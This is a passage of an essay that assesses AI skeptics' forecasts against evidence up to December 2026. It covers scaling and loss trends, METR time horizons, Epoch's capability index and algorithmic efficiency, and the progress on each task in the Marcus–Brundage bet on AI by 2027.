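The claim of diminishing returns therefore holds up, but it was never in dispute. Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and his colleagues had published a similar law in 2020, and companies built larger models knowing what it implied. They disagreed with Marcus about how much a given fall in loss matters.

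The formula can't settle that, because an average over all tokens can hide large changes in a few important ones. Suppose one token in a hundred decides whether an answer is right, and a better model raises the probability of the correct token from 5% to 50%. The loss on that token falls by 2.30, but the average loss falls by only 0.023, which would look like almost no progress.

### GPT-4.5 and the turn to reasoning

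In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all run into problems with their next models. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model so far, the following February. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, most people found it disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

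OpenAI had meanwhile found another way to improve its models, by building reasoning models that used reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. This approach also had diminishing returns. In the charts OpenAI published with o1, each similar gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power again.

Figures from December 2026 allow a comparison of the two routes. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss measures only the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, gives several of the scores he cites from Anthropic's own index of general capability. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3's loss was about the same as GPT-4o's.

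| Model | Loss after the first stage | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o's | 149 |

The larger GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, but o1 gained 15.5 points and o3 gained 22 with almost no improvement in loss. GPT-4.5 was disappointing mainly because a cheaper method had already produced larger gains. OpenAI may also have changed the later training of GPT-4.5, so its comparison with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of size.

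Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated much of this in their essay. They expected that computation at answer time could bring rapid gains, because developers had barely begun to use it, but that the gains would be unpredictable and vary by subject. They also noted that company leaders had switched within weeks from promising that larger models would keep improving to promoting the new method, and concluded that outsiders should not trust such forecasts.

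### GPT-5 and METR's time horizons

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 to a cool reception, and Marcus called it overhyped and underwhelming. But GPT-5 is weak evidence about whether larger models stop improving, because OpenAI did not make it much larger. Earlier GPT models had each used about a hundred times as much computation as the one before. *Transformer* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations to continue the pattern.

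Whether progress as a whole was stalling is a separate question, and the best-known evidence on it comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its time horizon, which METR calculates in three steps:

1. Human experts do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. AI agents attempt the same tasks.
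3. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, which may be only minutes. The paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The table combines the paper's figure for o3 with a list from the newsletter Understanding AI.

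| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |

The horizon grew 45-fold in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, doubling about every five months. METR's first estimates at the time of GPT-5's release were lower, at 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). That is a 1.5-fold increase in under four months. A seven-month doubling time predicts 1.45-fold, so GPT-5 was almost exactly on the long-term trend. It disappointed people who had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

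Time horizons kept growing in 2026. METR estimated that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at more than ten hours. By November, METR had added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, for an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the doubling time is four months and that some capabilities still follow an exponential curve.

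### How far to trust the horizons

Estimates of long time horizons are the least certain. METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the margin of error was 2.3 times the estimated horizon. The trend also depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes.

Success half the time is not enough for most jobs, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives a much shorter 80% horizon. GPT-5's was 25 minutes at release, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. The previous best was 20 minutes. This small gain in reliability supports Marcus's complaint, although the overall trend doesn't.

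Results on tidy test problems may also exaggerate what models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular extrapolations predicted. These findings are a strong objection to forecasts that AI will soon do projects that take people years. They give less support to the idea of a stall, since OpenAI's figure still rose.

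METR's November update found a similar gap for tasks that need judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The results fit the forecast in his 2024 essay that gains would be uneven.

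### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Software tasks are only one kind of work, so a broader measure is a useful check. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Anson Ho and colleagues describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). They give every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and choose the values that best explain all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. Old and new models rarely took the same tests, but models that took more than one benchmark link those benchmarks together, so a model from 2023 can still be compared with one from 2026.

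The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. o1-mini scores 136.6, o1 142.7 and o3 147.1. Scores rose about 13 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November 2025 and that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

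A recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread of posts, separates the index by developer. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once, which suggests a single large improvement that Anthropic adopted later. That is a reason not to expect the pace to keep doubling.

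Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic problem that a point on a capability index need not represent the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. A degree Celsius, by comparison, is the same amount of warming at any temperature. The scale could therefore partly account for progress that looks "twice as fast", or for a slowdown. This problem applies both to skeptics' claims that progress has hit a wall and to enthusiasts' claims that it is exponential.

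Even without exact measurements of how much models have improved, the claim that AI as a whole would stall has not held up. Later models have repeatedly completed tasks that every earlier model failed, which would not have happened if progress had nearly stopped in 2022 or 2024.

### Falling loss in 2026

OpenAI's data show that progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, slowed for several years. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 when predicting text from its codebase that they had not seen in training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from the later stage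 of training, apart from GPT-4.5's gains from its size.

Pretraining loss then began to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, excluding the company's internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the following nine months than in the previous three years.

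OpenAI may simply have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, says it was well known that OpenAI had failed to scale up the first stage of training for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the flat years reflect one company's troubles, and the steep drop afterward doesn't indicate how fast future progress will be.

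Flaws in the measurement may also partly explain the shape of the curve. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart does not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text.

The drop shows that the first stage of training had not reached its limit in 2024, when many people thought it had. Larger models may not have caused the improvement, since better training data or methods could also lower the loss of a model no larger than its predecessor. The chart gives dates but not the computing power used, and Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against it.

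### Better methods or more computing power?

Kaplan, an industry insider, writes that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress, meaning better ways to train and build models. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. That is less than a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed if it had followed the old pattern.

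The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In the replies to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), another LessWrong user notes that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. According to backslashN, the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the limit is stricter than it sounds.

Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continued for three years, developers could reach the same capability with 1/216 of the computation (6 × 6 × 6 = 216). A run of 10²⁶ operations would then achieve as much as a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ operations using the methods of three years earlier. The larger run would have cost far more than anyone could afford.

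The exact rate is uncertain. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an older Epoch AI estimate of about threefold a year, or only 27-fold over three years. That estimate measures the computation needed to reach a given loss, so it misses gains from reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues use benchmark scores, which include those gains.

Kaplan's account supports the skeptics' view of what caused progress. They said that size would not be enough and that the field needed new ideas, and the leading companies found and used them. The claim that scale alone will not reach human-level AI has held up, but only in the weak sense that an impossibility claim can, because nobody has yet disproved it by building human-level AI from size alone. Since 2024, the leading developers have stopped relying on size alone.

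But methods and computing power are hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A company that had stopped scaling up in 2020 might have tried the design and rejected it because the gain was small.

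Finding better methods also takes many experiments. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, and Anthropic's spending on it grows about fourfold a year (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Much of that money pays for serving customers, but the company does not appear to have given up on scale. The skeptics were partly right about a shortage of ideas, but their forecast failed because they expected the shortage to last longer than it did. It may ease further. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

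### Marcus's case for hybrid systems

Marcus attributes the progress to neurosymbolic AI, which he has advocated since 2001. It combines neural networks with symbolic programs, whose explicit rules people can read. After the source code of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code leaked, he declared in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Anthropic had taken this approach. He pointed to a 3,167-line file at the program's center that works by fixed if-then rules and has 486 branching points. "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling," he wrote. "It's better because it is neurosymbolic." In a post on May 12, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code, and called the product's success a complete vindication.

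He is right that Claude Code is more than a language model. It also includes ordinary software that searches files, runs programs and returns the results to the model, so the model can find its own mistakes. Without these tools, the model could not run the code it writes. Claude Code is also good evidence against the view that a large network would need nothing else.

The symbolic part may not explain the improvement. If-then rules can pass a command to the right tool, but they can't fix a bug in an unfamiliar program. The language model has to determine what to change and write the new code. In 2023 a popular program called AutoGPT put GPT-4 in a similar loop with access to tools, and it often repeated itself without making progress. It already had the loop but needed a better model.

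A commenter on Marcus's post, who is no admirer of language models, unintentionally strengthened this objection. The commenter recalled that OpenAI had already put simple symbolic checks around GPT-3, such as string matching to catch forbidden content. If symbolic code was there from the start, its presence alone cannot explain why agents later became so much better.

The capability scores support the same conclusion. In Kaplan's figures, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at about the same loss, and Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. As Marcus could point out, the programs that check answers during training are symbolic, but they only decide which attempts to reward. What the model learns this way ends up in the same kind of neural network that he said was hitting a wall.

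Pachocki takes nearly the opposite view to Marcus. He writes that the techniques around a model mostly harness intelligence that comes from training it to predict a very large body of data. This goes too far if it means that loss is a sufficient measure of capability, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Raschka more sensibly credits the first stage of training with giving a model knowledge, the later stages with letting it use that knowledge, and the surrounding software with letting it apply the knowledge to a task.

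Marcus's argument for hybrids has partly held up. Developers now routinely combine language models with conventional software, as he recommended, but most of the improvement in the models themselves came from training. He does not regard Claude Code as the final goal. In a 2020 article, "The Next Decade in AI", he called for systems with explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world, and he now describes neurosymbolic AI as only the starting point. He writes that the other parts will come "in time" but gives no date by which to check this.

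## Ten tasks in Gary Marcus's bet on AI by the end of 2027

On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October after six years, agreed on ten specific tasks and bet on how many of them AI could do by the end of 2027. The bet covers different doubts from Marcus's claims about understanding and reliability in *Rebooting AI* and *Taming Silicon Valley*, which are too broad for any single experiment to settle.

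Marcus had wanted such a bet for some time. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his AI forecasts. Marcus later made Musk two offers of a million dollars and writes that he got no response to either.

### The terms

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks. Marcus and Brundage explain in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Each also promised to donate his own sum even if he wins, so the winner in effect decides where all $22,000 goes.

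At those stakes, someone who cared only about the money would need to be at least 91% sure of winning (20/22) to take Brundage's side, but would take Marcus's side at any chance better than 1 in 11. The odds are therefore evidence of Brundage's confidence but not much evidence of Marcus's, and the two men ask readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. In January 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

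A panel that both men accept will decide the bet, with broad discretion and months to deliberate if needed. The judges must assess whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, which the terms put at around $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of work per task. AI can therefore pass a task even if no company has built a product for it. Developers may use more than one system and tailor a system to a task to some extent, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

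Both men agreed that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The list has since become a reference point in arguments about the term AGI. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus responded by citing the ten tasks, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

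### Where the ten tasks stand

The marks below are informal because the judges have not ruled. "Close" means AI has done most of a task or a somewhat easier version of it. "Not shown" means the evidence falls well short of the task as worded.

| Task | Best evidence by December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarize it without inventions or spoilers | 2024: a Google model answered questions about an old silent film | Not shown |
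| Follow a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | End of 2025: a reviewer of forecasts thought AI could perhaps do it | Close |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | 2026: several models invented nothing about one computer scientist | Close |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | September 2026: GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on unfamiliar puzzle games | Close |
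| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | November 2026: courts were recording fewer invented cases than early in the year, but still some | Not shown |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Early 2026: agents did months' worth of programming, with bugs | Close |
| Write Pulitzer-level books, both fiction and nonfiction, with little or no human involvement | August 2026: a forecaster impressed by AI's other progress still called its writing poor | Matter of taste |
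| Write Oscar-level screenplays with little or no human involvement | August 2026: the same general criticism of AI writing | Matter of taste |
| Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | October 2026: hundreds of new mathematical results, most from a single prompt | Close |
| Convert published proofs into a form that a program can check | November 2026: all 20 papers in a trial passed the checker, and 13 were fully faithful to the original | Close |

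The evidence is weakest for the film task. In February 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro model could analyze the plot of a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton. The model had probably read about the film, which is old, and a silent film does not test whether a model can follow dialogue. Novels are easier because a model can take in the whole text at once. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, says AI could "perhaps" pass a reading task by the end of 2025.

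Evidence for biographies comes mainly from Monperrus's test. The bet's standard is an obituary of the length and quality found in *The New York Times*, which contains many more facts than his questions covered and also has to be engaging. The standard for legal briefs is stricter and allows no invented cases. This part should be achievable because a program could look up every citation before a lawyer files the brief, but fewer invented cases in court do not show that AI can write a persuasive brief.

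If the judges reject AI's work on both prize-level writing tasks, Brundage needs AI to succeed at all eight of the others. Even if each of those had an independent 90% chance of success, he would win only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Marcus could win even if AI became excellent at everything with a checkable answer.

Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025 held up. *2025 in AI predictions* judges it correct. Marcus had added that he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. The forecast was safer than his side of the bet because it gave AI only a year and required a single system to do the tasks.

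In early September 2026, Marcus put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero", which is still defensible in December on a strict reading of the wording. But Marcus (2026) also wondered in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* whether the new model could make progress on any of the ten, even though the post began with the model's score on unfamiliar video games, which was progress on one of them.

### Ten thousand lines of code

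The programming task is to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or through conversation with a non-expert. Joining existing code libraries does not count. Models could already write short programs when Marcus and Brundage made the bet, so the difficulty lies in writing a long program reliably and without bugs.

By early 2026 length was no longer the main obstacle. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes experiments with two software projects that would each take 3 to 30 person-years. Agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. The researcher spent an hour or two writing instructions, much of which he could reuse, and later gave occasional reminders. One program matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, but it lacked some features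 and had various bugs. Redwood Research also mentions a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.

The agents succeeded by testing their own work. An agent writes a large set of tests for the program it is building, then changes the code, runs the tests, looks at what failed and tries again for as long as its budget lasts. The tests usually expose a bad decision, so it rarely ruins the project. This works well when tests are easy to run and capture what the user wants, as they do when the agent is replacing an existing program and can copy its behavior. It works less well when quality is a matter of judgment, and Redwood Research found the code in both projects badly written.

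According to the same post, the 50% time horizon for such easily tested work was between a month and several years as of March 2026. Its forecast for the 90% time horizon was only hours or days, even by the end of the year. The second figure matters more because the bet is about reliable work.

Even a low error rate makes a long bug-free program unlikely. Suppose an agent leaves an average of one bug per 5,000 lines, scattered at random. A 10,000-line program would then average two bugs and have about a 14% chance (e⁻²) of having none. For an even chance of no bugs, the agent could leave no more than one bug per 14,400 lines or so. Few professional programmers would meet that standard either, so the judges may accept a program in which careful testing finds no bugs.

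On that looser reading, the task is close to being met. Agents write programs far longer than 10,000 lines, but the specialist at Redwood Research knew which measurements and tools to ask for, which a non-expert would not. More recent models are stronger but not uniformly reliable. According to OpenAI figures collected by AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a computer.

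### New video games

Marcus and Brundage asked for a system that can learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in its world. Old games are a poor test because players have written guides that end up in training data. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, avoids this problem by using games that its designers invented for it. The games are abstract and turn-based, and people can solve all of them. They come without instructions, so the player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it.

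ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model from September 3, 2026. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes its moves back.

| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Best score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Only the notes it chooses to write down | 62.7% | about $26,000 |
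| Provider adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% | about $19,000 |

Astra also used fewer actions than the median person ARC Prize had tested on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to keep track of the game and plan its moves.

The adapter used for the higher score contains no information about the games, so it falls well within the tailoring that the bet allows. The standard harness discards everything the model did not write down, whereas a human player remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. OpenAI had found in July that similar settings tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that model solving all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the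 first.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November, again with the adapter. The best entry in ARC Prize's competition, whose winning programs are open source and can run offline, scored 72.56%. The ability to learn such games is therefore not limited to one company's most expensive model.

Commercial games are longer and more varied. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a newsletter, describes in its author's August review of her own forecasts how Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over months. In June Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, close to what a ten-year-old might need. Agents did worse at the strategy card game *Slay the Spire*. Even with a harness designed for the game, they won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher.

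Winning at the lowest difficulty arguably shows that a player knows the basics, which is all the bet requires. The larger gap is that the bet covers "almost any" game, while ARC-AGI-3 uses turn-based games that give the model unlimited time to think about each move. A racing game does not allow that. Models have met the puzzle half of the task, but showing that they meet the other half would require results from new games that run in real time.

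Marcus found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds explicit, symbolic models of the games, as he had long recommended, and said the key question was how robust this ability is. However, Astra does this without a separate symbolic program, writing down the rules the same way it writes any other text.

### Formalizing published proofs

Davis framed the task of formalizing proofs, which means translating them into a language such as Lean. The original wording covered "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about this, Marcus and Brundage narrowed the task in a footnote. A system now has to formalize 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, with no failures. The papers may rely only on results that formal libraries already contain, or that someone could add by reading at most N further pages. Marcus and Brundage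 have not yet set N.

That limit removes much of the difficulty. A typical paper depends on dozens of earlier theorems, and a system must formalize any that the library lacks before it can start on the paper's new ones. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested frontier models on 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources. Their success depended less on the field of mathematics than on whether they could formalize the missing prerequisites.

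Progress was quick in 2026. In June *Beyond the Library* (2026) described a system that had formalized the main theorems of seven research papers, though for five of them it assumed outside theorems that it had not proved. By October the mathematician Scott Armstrong was formalizing research papers in a day or two each. One, a 145-page paper of his own, took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines of Lean. In April he had not expected to be formalizing his own articles by the end of the year. In *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026), Armstrong explains that he uses ordinary $200 subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT, with one agent directing up to a dozen others. Cheaper models write most of the code and get about 80% of it right, and stronger models repair the rest.

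The trial most like the bet comes from Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, who happened to choose 20 papers. Their system works in stages:

1. It extracts every definition, lemma and theorem from the paper and records which ones depend on which.
2. One agent writes each statement in Lean, a second compares it with the paper, and a third corrects any difference.
3. Other agents write the proofs, beginning with the statements that the rest depend on.
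4. If the agents fail repeatedly and conclude that an assumption is missing, they may add it to the statement.

All 20 projects passed Lean's checks with no gaps in the proofs. Four experts then compared the Lean statements with the originals and found 473 of 494 faithful. The other 21 came from seven papers, and the remaining 13 papers had no discrepancies.

Lean cannot catch such discrepancies, because it checks only whether a proof establishes the statement in the file, not whether that statement matches the paper's. Suppose a paper proves that a method always reaches the best answer, but the Lean version assumes that the method settles on some answer. The Lean proof may be correct, but it proves less than the paper did. The fourth stage can introduce this kind of error.

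A system that gets each paper fully right 65% of the time, as in this trial, has about a 1 in 5,500 chance of meeting the bet's requirement of 20 out of 20. For an even chance, it would need a success rate of about 97% per paper. The trial also covered only one field, mathematical optimization, and the researchers had first built a library of background results for it. Bai and colleagues corrected all the discrepancies by hand. The bet allows ten person-weeks of effort, but its terms leave open whether repairs count toward that.

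Cost is not an obstacle. The 20 projects used about 2.2 billion tokens, not counting a final cleanup stage. They would stay within the bet's million dollars at any price below about $450 per million tokens, and AI companies usually charge much less than that.

Google DeepMind has done this on a much larger scale. In early December it released Lean versions of about 28,000 papers in mathematics and computer science, in nearly 240,000 files, according to 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026). The system had flagged a key claim as disproved in 1,109 of the records. Some of those papers may contain errors, but a claim can also be flagged because it was mistranslated into Lean. Google DeepMind had not contacted the papers' authors. On the project's website, *Formal Papers*, it warns that people still need to check whether the Lean statements are faithful to the papers.

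In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean experts, including Avigad and Buzzard (2026), accept that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems but fear that careless mass formalization will do lasting damage. Their concern is how mathematicians will use the results, whereas the bet requires only a correct formal version. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, offer a basic set of prompts for any paper under 150 pages that needs nothing beyond Mathlib, which is close to the kind the footnote describes. AI is more likely to pass this task before the deadline than any of the other nine, and an expert audit of 20 papers from different fields could settle whether it has.

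### Books, screenplays and discoveries

No measurement can show that a novel deserves a Pulitzer Prize, and prize juries often disagree. The judges will have to rely on their taste, though they could reduce bias by reading human and machine work without knowing which is which. Planned Obsolescence had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and games, but in August it still mentioned "how poor AI agents' writing still is". A screenplay may be easier to write than a book because it is shorter, but it has to meet a similarly high standard.

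Judging the task on discoveries depends more on the bet's wording than on taste. The discoveries must be made "with little or no human involvement". The Riemann proof probably fails that condition because of the human guidance that Marcus stresses, but the 3-SAT method would meet it.

There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, however, and Marcus could argue that a "scientific" discovery has to be about the natural world. Brundage could answer that "Nobel-caliber" describes how important a discovery is, whatever its subject. The judges would also have to decide whether a result that few people yet understand has shifted a paradigm.

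Litt's experience is a reason not to bet on slow progress in mathematics. In 2025 he bet that AI would not be able to write papers fit for a leading journal within five years. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he conceded in August 2026.

### Robots and driverless cars

Marcus's earlier lists included physical tasks, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. He and Brundage left these out because they did not want the bet to depend on unpredictable hardware advances, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. The omission helps Brundage, since robots have improved much more slowly than language models.

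*Rebooting AI* has a chapter on household robots called "Where's Rosie?", after the robot maid in the cartoon *The Jetsons*. Marcus and Davis argued that, besides moving well, a home robot has to recognize what is going on around it and foresee what its actions will do. They thought machines of the time were far from managing this.

Robots that do general housework are still not in ordinary use. Marcus predicted that in 2026 humanoid home robots such as Tesla's Optimus would be "all demo and very little product". In September he asked Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, about Musk's plans for a billion humanoid robots. Brooks replied that no humanoid robot in use is anywhere near even 1% as productive as a person, and that the figure is barely rising. Brooks was giving an expert opinion, not a measurement, and he has criticized humanoid robots for years. But no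 product on the market is evidence against his view, so the claim about household robots is upheld.

Driverless cars have done better. Marcus and Davis argued in 2019 that cars trained on examples coped with routine traffic but could not be trusted in unusual situations without a human ready to take over. Waymo, a sister company of Google, began offering the public rides without a human driver in the Phoenix area in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. Its own researchers found that, over 56.7 million miles, its cars had lower rates of crashes with injuries than human drivers.

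These cars operate only in areas that Waymo has prepared for, and staff can advise a car that gets stuck. The claim partly held up, because driverless cars now carry passengers every day but no company sells one that can drive anywhere a person can. Marcus seems to expect this to last. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lists his forecast that in 2029 driverless taxi rides will be common but available in fewer than half of the world's cities of more than 100,000 people.

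## Can AI predict how people's lives will turn out?

The boldest forecast in Narayanan and Kapoor's book is that predictive AI "not only does not work today but will likely never work", because human behavior is inherently hard to predict (reprinted in Spike, 2024, *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI*). Marcus's bet does not test this forecast, since none of its ten tasks involves predicting what a person will do.

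AI Snake Oil's *A sneak peek into the book* says that many tools for social prediction "perhaps will never work". The publisher's description in the library record for *AI snake oil* makes the stronger claim that predictive AI "can never work". It is fairest to score the book's own version, which is a hedged forecast with no date.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "work" to mean working as advertised. They accept that software can find broad patterns, for example that people with jobs are more likely to repay loans, but they object to using such patterns to decide what happens to a particular person. They are much more positive about generative AI, although they consider the products immature and unreliable.

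Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Snake Oil*, cite missing information as one reason to doubt that AI can predict how people's lives will turn out. They imagine three defendants with the same age, criminal record and family history. One is remorseful, one is innocent, and one is eager to complete the crime. A program given only the shared facts must assign all three the same risk score.

Another reason is that people respond to predictions. Developers once built a system to estimate how long patients would live after a kidney transplant, so that those expected to live longest could go first. But patients would have had a better chance of a transplant if their kidneys failed at a younger age, which would have given them less reason to look after their kidneys. The developers dropped the idea after consulting patients and doctors.

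Some products fail for reasons other than the difficulty of predicting the future. In a talk at MIT, Narayanan described software that rates job candidates from 30-second videos. Murray writes in *How to spot real value in AI* that adding a bookshelf to the background or removing a pair of glasses radically changed the scores.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best evidence for the forecast comes from a 2017 competition. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020), whose many authors include Narayanan, describes the results. The data came from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, and had visited the children's homes.

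The organizers gave participants 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age 9. They also supplied six outcomes, measured at age 15, for half of the families and asked participants to predict the same outcomes for the other half. In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries, and many used machine learning.

The organizers scored the entries by R², the share of the squared error that a model removes compared with guessing the average for everyone. An R² of 0 means no improvement over that guess, and 1 means perfect prediction. For yes/no outcomes, the last column of the table gives the share of families in the training data who experienced the outcome.

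| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² | Share of families |
|---|---|---|
| Child's grades | about 0.2 | – |
| Household's material hardship | about 0.2 | – |
| Child's grit (perseverance) | about 0.05 | – |
| Eviction | about 0.05 | 6% |
| Main caregiver laid off | about 0.05 | 21% |
| Main caregiver in job training | about 0.05 | 23% |

An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than if one guessed the average every time (√0.8 ≈ 0.89). At an R² of 0.05, it is less than 3% smaller.

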